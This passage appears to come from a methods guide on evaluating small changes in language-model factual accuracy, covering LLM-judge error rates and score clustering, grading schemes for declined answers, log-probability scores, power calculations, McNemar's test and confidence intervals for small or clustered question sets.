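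A scorer's error rates can be safely reused when only the proportion of correct answers changes, as when the same model, with the same prompt, answers a new batch of similar questions. Reuse may also be safe across models if every answer is a bare name that the scorer compares with a reference, since such answers vary little in style. It is unsafe when the answers change in length, tone, format or type of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers. That works if length is the only difference that affects the scorer's error rates.

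Steering is meant to change what the model writes, so a researcher should assume that scoring errors differ between conditions until an audit of both shows otherwise. Showing that the errors are similar enough can take more labeling than a shared audit set saves. In the steering example, a 1.5-point difference in sensitivity is enough to bias the corrected keyword result by one point. Estimating that difference to within ±1.5 points would take about 3,000 answers per condition that people have marked correct, and a researcher with that many labels has little reason to share an audit set between conditions.

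### The missing error rates

The error rates cannot be calculated from these formulas, and they vary widely with the scorer, its prompt, the questions and the model that answers them. In Fiedler's tests, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers in biology but only 51.2% in engineering. In Li's tests of coding agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 7.5% of one agent's failed fixes and 95.0% of another's, and it tended to accept a larger share from more capable agents. A published sensitivity or specificity is therefore weak evidence about a different experiment, even one with the same judge.

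The human marks also contain errors, though every formula in this section assumes they are correct. In AgentRewardBench, two experts who labelled the same 84 attempts agreed on only 89.3% of them. If people also find wordy answers more convincing, a result corrected using an audit will contain that bias.

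## How fine a change each kind of score can register

A scorer that makes no errors can still miss a small improvement, because scores change only in steps. The size of those steps depends on the number of questions, the verdicts available for each answer, and which points on its scale a judge uses.

### Too few questions

On a test of 20 questions, each question is worth 5 percentage points. If steering raises a model's true accuracy by 2 points, the expected gain is 0.4 of a question, but the score on any single run will either stay the same or move by at least 5 points, possibly in the wrong direction. With *n* questions, the smallest possible change in the score is 100/*n* points, which is 0.1 points on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. The smallest change that can be reliably detected is larger, because chance alone often moves a score on 1,000 questions by more than a point.

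Some researchers have the model answer each question several times and average the results. With ten runs of 20 questions, the score can change in steps of half a percentage point, but it is still weak evidence of how the model would do on other questions, because every run uses the same 20.

If a model already answers a question correctly every time, its score on that question cannot rise. *SimpleQA Verified* therefore removed questions that all of its leading test models got right, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 58.4 to 55.6. A weak model's score has little room to fall. GPT-5 Nano answered only 10.2% of the final set correctly, so it has few correct answers to lose if a treatment damages its knowledge.

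### What a yes-or-no verdict discards

One question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the day, month and year of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's birth (June 24, 1896). Suppose a model first says it doesn't know, and after some treatment answers "1896". It has gained knowledge, but a strict scorer marks both replies wrong. The same scorer also gives the same mark to "I don't know" and a confident false date.

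Token F1 gives partial credit, but, as in the table of six replies, it can score a false answer above a correct but incomplete one. Here "1896" scores 0.50, while the false date "June 24, 1986" scores 0.67.

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, measured how well such scores predict human verdicts. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer that people accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen answer they rejected. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Token F1 reached 0.78, while GPT-3.5's direct ratings on a five-point scale reached 0.88.

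### Judges that favour round numbers

A judge that scores from 0 to 100 seems to offer much finer steps. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15,406 answers from various models to 4,000 prompts. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) assessed every answer for helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity. The judges' prompts differed only in the last instruction, which asked for accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. The judges replied without reasoning first, and the researchers always took the most probable output.

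On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values. Multiples of five made up 74.7% of Nemotron's scores, 95.9% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. The count of values used overstates the resolution, because some values hardly ever occurred. A better measure is the number of effective levels, which is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. A judge that used eight values equally often would give the same score to one pair in eight, so it would have eight effective levels.

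| Format | Available levels | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top-scored answer was also GPT-4's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The ranges cover the three judges. In practice, the 0–100 scale gives two to three times as many levels as the 1–5 scale, although it has about twenty times as many possible scores. It did help the judges pick the answer GPT-4 liked best, which a random choice would match 36% of the time, but GPT-4's preferences are a weaker standard than human ones. The judges were also scoring general answer quality, and scores for short factual answers may cluster differently.

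Which scale ranks first can also depend on the statistic used to compare them. Accept-or-reject ranked first for two of the three judges under Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of agreement between two rankings that partly discounts ties. The 0–100 scale ranked first for all three under tau-a, which gives no credit for a tie. Suppose the true order of three answers is *a*, *b*, *c*, and a judge accepts *a* and *b* but rejects *c*. The verdicts don't distinguish *a* from *b*, yet tau-b is 0.82, while tau-a is 0.67.

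LLM judges have long tended to cluster their scores around a few values. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries on a 1–100 scale. Across 64,000 ratings, the models gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92 and almost never scored below 60. The degree of clustering varies by judge. According to *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), GPT-OSS models spread their scores for mathematical solutions across a 1–10 scale, while Qwen3 models bunched them near 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an extreme case in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). It could give half points on Thai bar-exam essays, but the 15 scores that were compared with other graders' were all either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent, so the problem lay in how it used the scale.

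A judge's tendency to pick certain numbers can also shift the average score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales and converted the results to a common 0–100 range. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum 78.9% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most frequent score was 7.0, which converts to 80. That scale is contrived, but ordinary scales also produced different averages. On 448 science questions with known answers, the average was 77.5 with a 0–5 scale and 73.1 with a 0–1 scale. Telling the judge to give fully correct answers the maximum removed much of the discrepancy on the unusual scales. Even with that instruction, a comparison between two conditions should use the same scale for both.

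Even when a judge's scores cluster on a few values, their average can show small changes. If a judge rounds to the nearest five and the answers vary in quality, a slight general improvement raises some scores from 85 to 90, and the mean over 1,000 answers can rise by half a point. Averaging fails to show the improvement when most answers already have the same score, especially the maximum.

Studies differ on which scale is best. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation with human experts' scores of 0.43 on a 1–10 scale, 0.38 on 1–100 and 0.34 on 1–5. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a 0–5 scale and the worst on 0–10. The first study measured whether judges and people put the answers in the same order, and the second measured whether they gave the same scores. Ties reduce agreement on order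 more than agreement on scores.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

The SimpleQA rules of Wei and colleagues separate false answers from missing ones. They grade an answer as "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, and as "not attempted" if it neither contradicts the reference nor gives it in full. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other is not attempted. If the reference answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect and "around 100k" is not attempted.

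The third grade adds another boundary where the grader can make mistakes. *SimpleQA Verified* looked for grading problems by grading each response ten times with a high degree of randomness and examining the responses whose grades varied most. The grader often had trouble with soft refusals, claims that the information doesn't exist, approximate numbers, and correct answers with extra detail.

Under the team's revised prompt, the judge should grade only the part of the reply that answers the question. Counts up to 50 must be exact, larger quantities up to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and anything above that may be off by about 5%. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one counted as incorrect under the original prompt and now counts as not attempted. A treatment that makes a model list more possibilities would therefore raise the error rate under the original prompt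 and the number of answers counted as not attempted under the revised one.

Three-way grading is still used, with variations. The judge prompt in *Cortex* (October 2026) counts an answer as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) adds a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are right but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. It also tells models to answer only if they are confident. The prompt on Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page instead describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Results from the two tests therefore reflect different instructions about guessing as well as different questions.

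How the three counts become one score determines when guessing pays. Plain accuracy rewards any guess with a chance of being right. For *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* declined answers, the F1 score over questions is

F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

F1 rewards guessing whenever the model's confidence is more than half its current F1, so a model with an F1 of 40% gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues give a higher threshold of 50%. They also describe a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a declined one and −*p* for a wrong one. Guessing then raises the expected score only when confidence is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 1 and 90% when *p* is 9.

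### When a model declines more often

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. Steering then makes it decline 200 questions at random and leaves its other answers unchanged. It now has 320 correct answers and 480 wrong ones.

| Score | Before | After | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct out of all questions | 40% | 32% | worse |
| Error rate: wrong out of attempted questions | 60% | 60% | none |
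| Truthfulness: correct or declined, out of all questions | 40% | 52% | better |
| F1 over questions | 40.0% | 35.6% | worse |
| Average points with a penalty of 1 | −0.20 | −0.16 | better |

The TruthfulQA benchmark counts declined answers as truthful, as in the third row. Depending on how they count declined answers, researchers could report from the same replies that steering hurt, had no effect or helped.

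Changing the grading rule can also reverse a published ranking. In the 2025 results from *SimpleQA Verified*, GPT-4.1 answered 39.8% of questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly and declined 64.5%. If declining to answer counted as truthful, Claude Opus 4 would score 83.7% and GPT-4.1 would score 40.5%.

Declining is useful if the model declines questions it would have got wrong. Had the steered model declined 200 such questions, its accuracy would have stayed at 40% and its error rate would have fallen to 50%. Counting how many of the declined questions the unsteered model answered correctly shows whether this happened. If the model declines at random, the count is 80 out of 200, the same 40% as in the whole set. Prompting the model to always guess avoids much of the problem, although steering may make it less likely to comply.

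### Partial marks

A judge can give partial marks if its prompt defines what they mean. RAGAS, a software library for testing systems that answer questions from documents, has a judge award 0 for no match with the reference answer, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. The judge does this twice, with prompts that present the answers in different orders, and RAGAS divides each score by 4 and takes the average (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, *Judge's Verdict*, 2025). The final score can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A score of 0.5 can mean either that the judge found a partial match both times or that it found an exact match once and no match the other time.

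People can use such a scale consistently. Han and colleagues had three experts mark each of 1,994 answers 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.80. Han and colleagues also tested 54 LLM judges, and half of them agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better.

Giving a partly correct answer half a mark is arbitrary, and the choice can decide whether a model's score rises or falls. Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and after the model is edited it gives 40 correct, 25 partly correct and 35 wrong ones. The score rises from 50 to 52.5 if partly correct answers earn half a mark each, but falls to 47.5 if they earn 0.3. A conclusion about the edit's effect is safe only if it holds for any reasonable weight.

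Yao and Barbosa base partial marks on entailment, where the truth of one statement guarantees the truth of another. GPT-3.5 first turns the question and each answer into a full statement. One question asks where the television show *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, and the reference answer is "Oak Island". The reply "Oak Island, a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia" entails the reference and adds detail. The reply "Nova Scotia" follows from the reference but is less specific. Accepting both kinds of reply raised measured accuracy by 10.1% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and by 6.5% on the trivia set TriviaQA.

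To grade the less specific answers, GPT-3.5 writes out the steps that lead from the reference to the answer. The score depends on either the number of steps or GPT-3.5's rating of their difficulty. Both scoring methods reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for token F1.

Entailment can miss vagueness and false details. "Somewhere in Canada" also follows from "Oak Island", so answers that a treatment makes vaguer may lose little credit. If a reply said the show is filmed on Oak Island but wrongly placed the island off the coast of Maine, it would still entail the correct filming location.

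### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A judge that writes "4" has also assigned probabilities to the other scores. Suppose it gives each of two answers a 60% chance of a 4. The first has a 35% chance of a 5 and a 5% chance of a 3, and the second has the reverse. The judge writes "4" for both, but the expected score, the sum of each possible score times its probability, is 4.3 for the first and 3.7 for the second.

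*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers for which people had a known preference. The expected score picked the preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 tests. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%. The written scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the expected score picked the preferred answer in 69% of those ties, so it registered real differences that the written scores missed.

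The method also makes a judge's scores more consistent with its direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined it with a 100-point scale, and the share of pairs on which Llama-3.1-70B's scores contradicted its own comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Using the written scores as well may help. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines several judges, the average rank correlation was 0.26 with written scores, 0.31 with probability-based scores and 0.37 with both.

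The researcher needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Sampling the judge repeatedly approximates them, but doesn't always improve the scores. For GPT-4, Stureborg and colleagues found that averaging ten samples raised the correlation with experts from 0.34 to 0.40 on a 1–5 scale but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.39 on a 1–10 scale. Reasoning also reduces the benefit, because a judge that has written out an argument tends to put nearly all the probability on one score. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's scores for single answers by more than half.

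If a judge assigns a 70% probability to "correct" on a factual question, the number reflects the judge's uncertainty, not how much of the answer is right. A treatment that makes the model's prose slightly odd could lower that probability across hundreds of correct answers. The written verdicts would not show this change, but the expected score would fall as though the answers had become less accurate.

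### Splitting long answers into claims

A single correct-or-incorrect verdict is least informative for long answers. If a biography contains ten claims and two are false, correcting one of them doesn't change the verdict, because the other error remains. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. With this method, the same correction raises the biography's score from 80% to 90%.

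This share ignores what the text leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing only two safe sentences. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) adds a measure of recall, which compares the number of supported claims in the answer with a chosen target. For the RoSE dataset, on which Stureborg and colleagues tested their judge, people measured coverage by recording which atomic facts from an article appear in its summary. Among other successors, VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that can be verified, and VeriFastScore (2025) reduces the computation needed by training one model to extract and check them together.

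Each stage can introduce errors. One program may treat "a French physicist born in 1859" as a single claim and another as three, which changes how much a mistake counts. The checker may reject a true claim because the source it uses doesn't mention it. Claims within an answer also tend to be right or wrong together, for instance when a model confuses two people with the same name, so 100 claims from ten biographies provide less information than 100 separate questions. The method adds little for a one-line factual answer, which often contains only one claim to check.

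### The log-probability of the correct answer

Interpretability researchers often bypass the written answer and use the probability that the model itself assigns to the reference answer. A model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …

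where each probability depends on the question and the earlier tokens. This score needs no judge and has no steps. It can register changes far too small to alter a word, and a continuous score of this kind can reduce the number of questions an experiment needs.

A large change in the probability of the correct answer may leave the model's answers unchanged. Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia, and each city is one token. Before steering, it gives Sydney a probability of 0.60 and Canberra 0.10. After steering, it gives them 0.45 and 0.30. The probability of the correct answer has tripled, so its log-probability has risen by 1.10 (in natural logarithms). If the model always writes the most probable token, it still answers "Sydney". If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it now answers "Canberra" 30% of the time instead of 10%.

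When two answers are close, a tiny change in their probabilities can change which one is most probable. If Canberra rises from 0.44 to 0.46 and Sydney falls from 0.46 to 0.44, the log-probability of the correct answer rises by only 0.04, but the most probable answer changes. The difference between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and its strongest rival is therefore more informative. In the first example, this difference rises from −1.79 to −0.41. That is a clear improvement, but the most probable answer changes only when the difference rises above zero. Experiments that edit stored facts often compare the new answer with the old one in a similar way.

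Averages of log-probabilities can mislead because very unlikely answers dominate them. Raising the probability of one correct answer from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the total, as much as raising 40 others from 0.80 to 0.95. The model could still write the same answers after all 41 changes.

The score also depends on wording. If steering makes the model start with "The capital is", the probability of "Canberra" as the first word falls, even if the full sentence is correct. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" also split the probability between them, so if the researcher measures only "FBI", a shift to the full name looks like a loss. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces this effect but favours names with predictable endings, such as "Federal Bureau of Investigation", where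 the last word is almost certain given the first three.

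## How many questions a small effect needs

Suppose a model answers 50% of 1,000 questions correctly. On another 1,000 questions of the same kind, it might get 48% or 52% because some sets happen to suit it better. Researchers have to distinguish a real effect from this chance variation, so they need more questions when the variation is larger or the effect they hope to find is smaller.

### Standard error, significance and power

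The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one set of questions to another. For an accuracy *a* on *n* independent questions, it is

SE = √[a(1 − a) / n]

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.1 points in this case, on each side of the score. If a researcher repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

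When two conditions use separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₀² + SE₁²), or 2.2 points in this example. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large. The significance level, usually 5%, is the share of experiments that would give a significant result if the treatment had no effect. At the 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 4.4 points here.

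Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. If the true effect were exactly 4.4 points, about half of such experiments would measure less than that by chance, so the power would be only 50%. To reach the usual target of 80%, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 standard errors in total, which is 6.3 points. This is called the minimum detectable effect. If steering truly raised accuracy by 3 points, the experiment would detect it only about 27% of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that steering does nothing.

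### Miller's formula

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, A and B, when both answer the same questions. A and B can also be the same model before and after an intervention.

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the minimum detectable effect as a proportion, so 3 points is 0.03. Because the formula squares it, halving the effect quadruples the number of questions.
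- α is the significance level, and z_α/2 is the number of standard errors that goes with it, 1.96 for 5%.
- β is the probability of missing the effect, so the power is 1 − β. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84.
- ω² describes how unevenly the difference between the models is spread over the questions. Each model has an average score on each question, the one it would get over endless attempts, and ω² is the variance across questions of A's average minus B's.
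- σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances that arise because a model may answer the same question differently each time, averaged over the questions.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that the researcher samples from each model per question.

In Miller's first example, σ_A² and σ_B² are zero and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% power then takes 969 questions.

The second example has only 198 questions, and the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next (σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6). The minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Sampling more than ten answers per question would help little, because it doesn't reduce ω². Even unlimited sampling would leave the minimum detectable effect at about 6.6 points. If more questions are available, adding them is a better use of the same computation. Ten answers to each of 198 questions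 make 1,980 answers per model. By Miller's formula, collecting one answer to each of 1,980 questions instead would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 4.2 points.

If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and no prior reasoning, the researcher can remove the sampling variance by using the probability it gives the correct token as the score. Miller calculates that this cuts the variance of the score by two thirds in an example where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. In the same example, sampling two answers per question cuts it by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. Using probabilities is harder with free-text answers, whose probability is split among different wordings.

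Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, just to reduce this variance. At temperature zero, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly always gets it right, and one with a 40% chance always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero the researcher can no longer reduce it by sampling more answers to each question.

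Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures how much repeated sampling helps in practice, which Miller's article does not. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang finds that when both models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually contributes more variance than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models at 50% accuracy must reach 11 percentage points to be significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. The effects detectable with 80% power are about 1.4 times as large as these significance thresholds.

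### The same questions in both conditions

When both conditions use the same questions and the model answers each question once, only discordant pairs affect the measured difference. The expression in brackets in Miller's formula then equals *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of questions that are discordant. A slightly more careful version, which statisticians use for planning this kind of test, is

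n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

Suppose steering fixes 6.5% of a model's answers and spoils 3.5%. The discordant share is 10% and the true effect is 3 points, so n = (0.620 + 0.265)² / 0.0009, or about 870 questions.

If each condition uses a separate set of questions, the number needed per condition is 7.85 × [a₀(1 − a₀) + a₁(1 − a₁)] / δ², where a₀ and a₁ are the two accuracies, δ is the difference between them, and 7.85 is the square of 2.80. Near 50% accuracy, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 4,350 questions per condition. The table gives the number per condition for 80% power at the 5% level.

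| True effect | Separate question sets, accuracy near 50% | Same questions, 25% discordant | Same questions, 10% discordant | Same questions, 10% discordant, 3% scorer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 190 | – | – |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 780 | 310 | 520 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 2,180 | 870 | 1,440 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 | 1,960 | 3,250 |

Two cells are empty because a gain of 10 points with only 10% of pairs discordant would mean that the treatment turned no correct answers into wrong ones.

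The discordant share matters almost as much as the size of the effect. Wang's measurements suggest a share of about 25% when two different models, both near 50% accuracy, each answer once. A mild intervention in a single model may leave most answers unchanged and produce far fewer discordant pairs, while a strong one may produce more. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five models on four benchmarks and found that a paired design needed fewer questions than an unpaired one in all 40 comparisons, by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula is for paired data.)

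A researcher can estimate *d* from a pilot run. If the model samples its answers, some pairs will be discordant even without a treatment. The researcher can check this by running the untreated model twice. If difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, two runs of the same model would disagree on a third of the questions.

Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that gives about half the number of questions needed. For models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores, the correct number is 1,028. Calculating with the variance of one model's score multiplied by 1 minus the correlation gives 515, because it leaves out the other model's contribution to the variance of the difference.

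### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Let *f* be the number of answers that the treatment fixes and *b* the number it breaks. If the treatment has no overall effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

χ² = (f − b)² / (f + b)

and the result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. In the example with 870 questions, the researcher would expect about 57 fixes and 30 breaks, which gives 27² / 87 = 8.4. Chance makes some experiments fall short of that, and about one in five fall below 3.84.

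When there are few discordant pairs, researchers calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new method and an old one attempt the same 20 problems, and the new one fixes 8 failures and breaks 1 success. The other 11 problems do not affect the test. The probability that nine fair tosses split 8–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 9) / 512 = 0.039, so the result is significant. The χ² approximation gives about 0.02, which overstates the evidence. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a model-comparison library that switches to the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs.

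At least six discordant pairs are needed for the exact test to give a significant result at the 5% level, since even five fixes and no breaks give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063. If 10% of pairs are discordant, an experiment on 20 questions would have two such pairs on average.

### Noise from the scorer

Now suppose the scorer gives the wrong verdict on a random 3% of answers in each condition. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.97, so J is 0.94 and a true effect of 3 points shrinks to a measured 2.82. The errors also create false discordant pairs. Among the 90% of questions where the treatment made no difference to correctness, the scorer makes exactly one error on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8%, and each of those looks like a fix or a break. The discordant share rises from 10% to 14.7%, and the number of questions needed for 80% power rises from 870 to about 1,440, mostly because of the false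 discordant pairs.

That figure is an upper bound for this rate of random error, because it assumes that the scorer's errors in one condition are unrelated to its errors in the other. If steering leaves an answer unchanged, a keyword scorer will give it the same mark both times, so even a wrong mark creates no discordant pair. If this held for every question on which correctness stayed the same, about 930 questions would be enough, and if it held for half of them, about 1,190. The bound does not cover scorer error rates that differ between the two conditions, and adding questions would not remove that difference.

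An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same text. A researcher can prevent this by scoring each distinct answer to a question once and reusing the verdict. But accidental reuse can make a judge look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had judges repeat their ratings to measure their consistency. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service that relayed the requests had returned stored replies.

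Anand's main result concerns an error that more questions cannot reduce, which arises when a judge rates one system's answers too generously across the board. Anand had nine judges rate the answers of 42 systems on a 0–5 scale. With one judge and 30 questions, the difference between two systems had to reach 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the question set, to be significant. With unlimited questions, the threshold would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28. Averaging over several judges or leaving out the weakest judges on Anand's panel lowers the threshold. These judges rated general quality, which depends more on taste than checking short answers against a reference does.

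Correcting for the judge's errors does not restore the lost power. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests hypotheses with an imperfect judge and estimates the judge's error rates from an audit set. In its simulations, the method kept false positives under control, but the chance of missing a real effect depended on the judge's reliability. Like the Rogan-Gladen correction, the method did better than human labels alone only when the judge had both high sensitivity and specificity.

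### Repeated samples and related questions

The formulas count independent questions. If a researcher samples 10 completions for each of 20 questions, the 200 completions are not 200 independent observations, because completions for an easy question tend to be right together and completions for a hard one wrong together. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

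where *m* is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

When difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, ρ is 1/3. The design effect for 10 completions per question is then 4, so the 200 completions give about as much information as 50 independent ones. At 50% accuracy, the correct 95% interval is about ±14 points, while treating all 200 completions as independent gives ±7. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to a given question, ρ is close to 1 and the 200 completions give little more information than 20 independent ones. The simplest correct analysis is to average the ten scores for each question and treat the 20 averages as the data.

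Different questions can also be related, for instance when several are about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping in real results made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H.

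The number of questions needed to compare two conditions depends on whether the difference between them varies from group to group. Kotawala found an extreme case on MMLU-Pro, where the fourth- and fifth-ranked models were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and treating the 14 subjects as groups raised the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. That correction is appropriate for generalising to other subjects, but too strict for a claim about these 14 in their existing proportions.

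Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested in November 2026 whether a researcher can predict, before running an evaluation, how much grouping will reduce its precision. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from varying numbers of templates and measured how much one model's score varied between draws. The last two columns show how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's score on the full pool.

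| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage if problems are treated as independent | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates, a common remedy, still missed it too often because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

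Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from other data, and a pilot on templates from 15 other source questions gave 0.74. The simple design effect then predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template draws used a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. A formula that allows for this predicted 3.49. After the evaluation, widening the ordinary intervals by the simple factor of 2.77 was enough to restore their coverage to about 93%.

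Existing results can replace the pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software tasks come from 12 code repositories, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical ratio for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The ρ for repositories was only about 0.04, so they mattered much less than the templates did.

Qiu recommends using as many sources as possible, with at least 15 in any pilot. With a ρ of 0.74, doubling the problems per template from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. But the mathematics results come from one small model, and ρ differs between models. Factual questions written from a template, such as "What is the capital of X?", may be grouped in the same way, but Qiu did not test any.

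### Intervals for small question sets

The standard intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is too poor for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. The failure is clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the model could still get other questions wrong.

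They tested the intervals on simulated evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and for each accuracy simulated 200 evaluations at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller sets. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also gave intervals that were too narrow, as did the usual methods for grouped questions and for paired comparisons.

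For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed accuracy and *z* is 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

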